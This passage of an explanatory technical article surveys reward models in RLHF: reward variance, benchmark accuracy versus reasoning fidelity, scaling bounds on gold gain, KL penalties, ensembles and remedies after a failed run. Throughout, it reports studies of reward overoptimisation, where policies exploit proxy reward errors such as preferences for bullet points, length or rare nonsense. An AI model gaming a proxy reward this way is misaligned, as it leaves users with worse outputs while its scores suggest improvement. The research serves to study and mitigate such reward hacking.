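The paper proves the general result that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. The same argument implies that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another, since the two policies produce different responses.

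The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They also made a perfectly accurate one with low variance by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. Three of the reward models show the pattern:

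| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the researchers included the perfectly accurate reward model knowing it would improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

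The five proxies are more relevant to public benchmarks. As the share of the policy's own responses in the proxies' training data fell, their accuracy on the policy's responses fell from 66% to 59%, while their accuracy on other models' responses rose from 63% to 76%. A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked the five in almost the reverse order of their accuracy on the policy's own responses.

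Low reward variance explains why a policy hardly improves, but accuracy still matters for explaining why people dislike a policy whose scores rose sharply. In another experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised the proxy reward most for every policy, but that model was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise to match. A team can easily check reward variance before training because it requires no human labels, only several responses to each prompt from the starting model.

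### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The written judgements of generative reward models make it possible to check their reasons as well as their accuracy. Lai and colleagues did this for the two reward models whose runs ended so differently. One was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. The other was RRM-32B, a larger model specially trained to compare responses. Their benchmark accuracies were almost identical:

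| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B's accuracy | RRM-32B's accuracy | Qwen3-14B: right verdicts with wrong reasons | RRM-32B: right verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each reward model then trained a separate copy of the Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. For every prompt, it compared the policy's response with a fixed response from another model, and the policy earned +1 if its response won and −1 if it didn't. Responses much longer than the fixed one automatically earned −1, so padding can't explain the results. Only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

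The paper illustrates the problem with the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A reward model that prefers the first response because of its bullet points chooses correctly, but it may also reward bullet points when the advice is bad. A benchmark that records only which response the model prefers would mark this choice correct, even though a policy can learn to exploit the preference for bullet points.

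To turn this into a score, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro, a large Google model, write a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, it combined comments from several human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks, it generated a justification from the correct verdict alone. Gemini-3-Pro then compared each reward model's reasons with the reference. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which a reward model gives both the right verdict and a matching reason. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B scored 44.5% and RRM-32B scored 30.6%.

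Lai and colleagues also trained new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version of each earned its training reward for a correct verdict alone. The other, called R-Align, had to give a matching reason as well. The policies started from an average of 53.9 on eight tests:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 fidelity score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
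| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training the 14B model on verdicts alone raised its accuracy but increased its share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align lowered that share to 29.2% and produced the best policy.

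Across all the reward models, the HelpSteer3 fidelity score, which checks a reward model's reasons, had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's average, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. Most of that difference comes from RRM-32B, whose run collapsed. Without it, the correlations for the six reward models in the table are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy.

That collapse could have other causes. RRM-32B, unlike Qwen3-14B, comes from a different model family than the policy, and the RewardBench 2 experiments suggest that such a mismatch can hurt. An unlucky random seed could also explain the collapse.

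The fidelity score also depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them. When Gemini-3-Pro acted as a reward model, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were marked as having wrong reasons, the lowest figure of any model tested. It may reason better, but it also had an advantage because the reference reasons were in its own style. A reward model that prefers a response for a different but equally good reason would score lower.

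Lai and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro's decisions with people's on 53 of Qwen3-14B's judgements and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). All 53 came from HelpSteer3, where the reference reasons are based on human comments. The check doesn't show how reliable the reference reasons are on the other two benchmarks, where Gemini-3-Pro supplied them itself.

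A team with a failed run can do a similar check without a reference model. Someone compares a few dozen pairs of the policy's responses and writes down the main reason for each choice before reading the reward model's explanations. If the explanations repeatedly cite good formatting where the person cited a factual error, the team has found a likely weakness. The team can then edit only the formatting and see whether the reward model's preference changes.

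### When the right answer depends on the user

Benchmarks with one right answer per prompt can't show whether a reward model suits users who want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 response pairs. Both responses in a pair are meant to be good in general, but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. No reward model tested exceeded 75.94% accuracy in any of the three subject areas.

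That figure may reflect missing information rather than poor judgment by the reward models. In the main test, they were given the question and the responses but nothing about the user. They could beat chance only because personal needs overlap with general preferences, or because the two responses also differ in quality. Human raters did find some difference in quality. On questions about society and culture, the preferred responses averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30.

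Ma and colleagues also ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the policies the models produced. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for two existing sets of personalised preferences. But with six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before it is clearly more than chance. The policy had only half a billion parameters, and another language model judged its responses. The results don't yet justify choosing a reward model by its score on this benchmark, even for a personalised assistant.

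### What a score can screen out

A benchmark score is most useful for catching broken reward models. A reward model that scores below chance may have learned from reversed labels and could make a policy much worse, as the one that scored 6.1 did. Scores for separate subjects are also worth checking. A team training a coding assistant should be wary of a reward model that is right on 44% of coding pairs, even if its average is high.

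A middling benchmark score isn't enough to blame the reward model for a failed run. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, a reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that averaged 60.2, while one that scored 68.0 produced a policy that averaged 60.4. A high score doesn't rule out the reward model as the cause either, because the highest scorers produced some of the weakest policies.

Good scores on several benchmarks add less evidence than they seem to. Across the 17 reward models in those experiments, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with scores on four other tests at 0.89 to 0.97. The reward models built on a different model scored well on all of them, so more benchmarks would not have revealed the mismatch. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to well-known tests. The RewardBench 2 team suspects this happened with the original RewardBench, because scores on the old and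 new versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own.

The team advises copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. This means using the same kind of preference data, but starting from a model in the same lineage as the policy and including prompts like those in the planned run. If a failed run used a downloaded reward model, one retrained this way is also a good candidate for a swap test.

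## How much improvement a given reward model can support

Zheng and colleagues hold that the reward model's quality sets an upper bound on the policy. The bound applies to how people judge the outputs, not to the proxy score. Its height depends mainly on the kind of errors the reward model makes and how much preference data it was trained on. How close a run gets to the bound also depends on when training stops.

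Researchers can partly estimate how much improvement a reward model can support, using formulas that come mostly from simulations in which a large reward model stands in for people. These formulas can help a team decide whether a failed run went on too long or needed a better reward model, but they can't be used to calculate exactly how good the policy should have been.

### Noise shrinks the gain without reversing it

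If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, a fixed share of any proxy gain is real, however far optimisation goes. The formula given earlier calculates that share from the reward model's accuracy. Gao and colleagues derive it from the variances:

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / [ Var(gold) + Var(noise) ]

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the share is 1/1.5, or two thirds. A response that scores 3 points above average is really only about 2 points better, because choosing high scores also means choosing lucky noise. (A reward model with this much noise would still rank about 80% of random response pairs correctly.)

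If a team's win rate is still rising, but more slowly than the reward model's scores predict, noise alone may explain the gap. If the win rate falls, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' sweep of KL penalties, and the optimiser is working properly, the reward model must be making errors other than noise.

### Errors that grow on unusual responses

Quality can fall when the reward model's errors are larger on bad responses than on good ones. Suppose 99% of the starting model's responses are ordinary, with normally distributed quality (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are bad, with a quality of −2. The reward model's scores for these are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3.

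This is what happens when selection keeps only responses above a certain score:

| Lowest score kept | Share of bad responses among those kept | Average quality of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 88% | −1.2 |

Selecting responses with higher reward model scores works well at first, since few bad responses score above 1 or 2. But ordinary responses almost never score above 4, so most of the responses that do are bad ones that the reward model has greatly overrated.

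Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in their simulations mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In one of their samples, a small reward model (12 million parameters) chose among answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates it picked "A sponge". From 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold reward model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold reward model has faults too.

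Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a more extreme possibility, heavy-tailed error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous values turn up now and then. Suppose a reward model gives 1,000 points to some piece of nonsense that the starting model writes once in a billion responses. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is tiny:

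0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

This change would barely increase the KL penalty, and 99% of the outputs would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence without any gain in true quality. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no maximum, true quality rises without limit as the penalty is weakened.

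Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs to Starling-7B found text that scored only about 2 points above average. This text was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would incur 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered very little of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think the falls that Gao and colleagues saw probably came from errors that depend on quality, as in the table above.

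A team can check for obvious heavy tails in the reward by scoring several thousand of the starting model's responses and plotting the scores. A few enormous scores would be a reason to cap the reward, though a cap can distort what the reward measures.

### Where quality peaks

To measure the rise and fall precisely, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

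Two simple laws fitted the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

best-of-n: gold gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d (a − b log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model, and they take different values for the two methods. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

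| Method | Value of d at the peak | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a / (2b) | a² / (4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |

(The paper's caption for a chart of peak best-of-n gains gives the formula a/(2b), which is the distance at the peak and not its height.)

Nobody derived these laws from theory, but the best-of-n law extrapolated well. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

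As an invented example, take a reinforcement learning run with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is 20 nats:

| KL divergence, in nats | Gold gain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 0.55 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

The peak is fairly flat, so a team doesn't have to hit it exactly. For any a and b, this law implies that a policy has 95% of the peak gain at half the ideal KL divergence and 92% at twice the ideal. At about 7.4 times the ideal, the gain is zero.

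In the reinforcement learning runs, b shrank as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. In the example, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises the gain at the peak from 0.90 to 1.34.

A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started with a higher score and gained less. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

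### What more comparisons can buy

A reward model needs a minimum amount of data to be useful. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models didn't need much less data to pass this threshold, though the paper mentions other internal results that contradict this.

Training on new comparisons improved the reward model more than repeating the same ones. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and also improved the gold scores.

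Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model of RLHF, they prove that

gold gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL budget, the limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, and M is the number of comparisons. The standard deviation of true quality across possible responses is σ. The probability that a given response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt is p, which represents how much comparisons on some prompts help with others.

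The proof has two parts, one for the KL budget and one for the data. Both assume that the true quality of each response is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The starting model chooses without knowing these qualities, so its expected gain is zero. A standard inequality limits the gain of any policy within K nats of the starting model to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K).

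For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so it can expect only average quality from them. The most it can do is find the best of the 2pM or so candidates it has information about. The best of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. (The 1 in the formula comes from allowing the policy to fall back on an average response.)

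If p is 0.01 and the KL budget is large enough not to matter, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26σ, and 100,000 allow at most 3.90σ. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the maximum gain by only about 20%.

The formula also suggests how far to optimise. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond log(201), or 5.3 nats, can't raise the limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the threshold is 7.6 nats. These thresholds are not stopping points for PPO, because they assume a policy that uses its KL budget perfectly, and PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

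To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. For each proxy, they recorded the best average gold gain that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. They then compared four curves. For the smallest proxy, these explained the following shares of the variation between ten data sizes:

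| Gain grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The returns clearly diminish, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. The first two curves fit the smallest proxy about equally well, with log M slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) had a statistically significant advantage when the labels were clean. Each curve had two adjustable constants, so the fits test the formula's shape, not the value of its ceiling.

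The results have other limitations. Some of the benefit of adding data may have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons, because the researchers added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 up to 1,000, with 300 pairs for each. They also trained no policies, and checked the result for reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the starting model. The formula assumes a normal distribution, but the gold scores within four prompts they examined were somewhat skewed.

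In practice, the most doubtful assumption is that comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A real reward model learns a lot about language and facts in pretraining, and what it learns from one response carries over to similar ones. It could therefore exceed the limit for any particular value of p, and nobody knows the right p for a real dataset. The formula is more useful as a guide to how much another batch of labels might add than as a limit.

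### KL penalties as a form of early stopping

The easiest remedy for overoptimisation is to stop training sooner. A stronger KL penalty seems to have much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty just made the run level off earlier.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward, so the proxy scores became more misleading. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. A penalty can still be useful for other reasons. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, it kept PPO stable.

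A KL limit that worked in one run may not suit the next. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training that replaces the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for varied outputs. Policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, but one with 2.8 billion overoptimised severely at similar KL values. When the largest policy was trained with the ordinary KL penalty, it stayed stable and its KL remained low.

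A team can also estimate the effect of different penalties before training, using a method from *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that needs only samples from the starting model. Each sample gets a weight of e^(r/β), where r is its proxy score and β is the strength of the penalty. The weighted average of the samples' gold rewards, minus their plain average, is the estimated gold gain that an ideal optimiser would achieve with that penalty.

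If the gain shrinks as β decreases, the reward model is leading the policy towards worse responses. Grading every sample would be expensive, since the estimates typically needed up to 1,000 per prompt. It is cheaper to draw a few hundred samples at random, in proportion to their weights, and have people compare them with ordinary samples. The method becomes unreliable when β is very small, because a handful of top-scoring samples carry nearly all the weight.

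In the same paper's experiments on summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the highest proxy reward possible at each KL value, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. So if a policy does worse than the estimate, both its optimiser and its reward model may have held it back.

### Whether ensembles help

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score every response together. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose five reward models score two responses as follows, and the penalty is half the variance of the scores:

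| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.68 |
| B | 1.2 from all five | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Averaging ranks A higher, even though one reward model gives it a very low score. The other two methods rank B higher. Taking the lowest score only makes sense if all the models use the same zero point for each prompt, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

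Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a small reward model on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of these to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score in the ensemble or penalising disagreement among its members prevented overoptimisation completely, but simply averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy.

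With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, and the policy improved much less as a result. The two methods' benefits added to those of larger reward models and more data.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after using human preference data. In best-of-n summarisation, they measured how often the chosen summary beat the starting model's, according to a larger reward model:

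| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that shared the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

In RLHF, the larger model's scores still fell in many runs where the ensemble's reward models shared a pretraining run. When the reward models came from different pretraining runs, the scores fell only for ensembles of the smallest models. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score worked worse.

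The results probably differ partly because of the labels. Coste and colleagues added random mistakes, which different reward models may fit differently, whereas human labels also reflect labelers' habits, which every reward model can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues found such a shared fault when they rewarded summaries for factual consistency: every reward model in the ensemble encouraged shorter summaries with fewer numbers, an easy way to avoid factual errors.

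Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors matter. If each of J reward models has an error variance of v, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average = v × [ 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J ]

In the earlier noise example, the error variance v was 0.5 and two thirds of the proxy gain was real. Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the variance to 0.1, which makes 91% of the gain real. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.3 and 77% of the gain is real. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that share above 80%.

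Comparing reward models with one another can't reveal an error they all share, as happened with the list-heavy outputs in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires either an outside measure of quality, such as human comparisons, or further assumptions about the errors.

Other work has tried to make ensembles less computationally demanding or easier to set up. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers gave PPO results similar to those of three separate models, again as scored by a larger reward model. The three outputs share almost the whole network, so they probably share many of its errors too.

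Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three ways of combining scores are special cases or approximations of one formula, in which the KL penalty β controls the degree of caution:

combined score = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) )

A very large β gives the average score, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average score minus a disagreement penalty equal to the variance divided by 2β, so a team would not have to tune that penalty separately.

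This shortcut can be very inaccurate with the weak KL penalties common in RLHF. With β at 0.1, the full formula gives response A a combined score of about −0.8, but the shortcut gives −7.6, far below the lowest individual score. Hahami and colleagues note this problem and add that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 70%. They report no training experiments, so it is unclear whether their formula produces better policies.

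### Choosing a remedy after a failed run

A team that has compared its checkpoints with the starting model can estimate where quality peaked. It converts each human win rate w into a reward gap, log(w / (1 − w)), and divides the gap by d. Under the reinforcement learning law, plotting these values against log d gives a straight line with slope −b and intercept a. The conversion is rough because it treats the gap as the same on every prompt.

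The checkpoints should lie on both sides of the peak. Suppose people prefer the policy 62% of the time at 4 nats and 66% at 9 nats. The fitted curve would peak at more than 2,000 nats, but if the first figure were 64%, it would peak at 18 nats. Even 800 comparisons per checkpoint leave a margin of error of more than 3 points, so nobody can predict the peak reliably from early win rates alone. A run that has already passed the peak has checkpoints on both sides of it, and the fitted curve then mainly smooths out the noise.

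If the gain at the peak is good enough, the team can use the checkpoint nearest to it, after confirming the result on fresh prompts. The team doesn't need a new reward model, and future runs with the same set-up can stop at about the same point. If people didn't prefer the policy at any checkpoint, stopping earlier won't help, and the cause is more likely to be low reward variance or an error present from the start than overoptimisation.

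When the gain was real but too small, the team has to improve the reward model. If the team has only a few thousand comparisons, the obvious choice is to collect more. If it already has 100,000, doubling them would raise the limit given by Aouad and colleagues' formula by less than 5%, assuming p is 0.01. The labelling budget would then be better spent on the policy's recent outputs, where the reward model is weakest.

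A team can run small trials to get some idea of whether to add data or use a larger reward model. It can train one reward model on half the data and another from a smaller pretrained model, then see which does worse. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whether more data or a larger model lowered the loss. The trials should test both reward models on pairs from late checkpoints as well as on held-out pairs.

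Retraining the reward model between rounds may help too. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning law predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. For the invented run above, two rounds would add 0.62 to a gain of 0.90, which seems implausibly large. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, some overoptimisation remained even after four rounds.

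Before building an ensemble, the team can check whether one would have caught the fault. It takes outputs from late in the run that people disliked, pairs them with preferred responses to the same prompts, and scores both with several other reward models, preferably from different pretraining runs. If most of these models rank the disliked outputs lower, an ensemble would probably have helped. If they all rank them higher, as the original did, an ensemble of those models would have failed in the same way, and the team needs different preference data.
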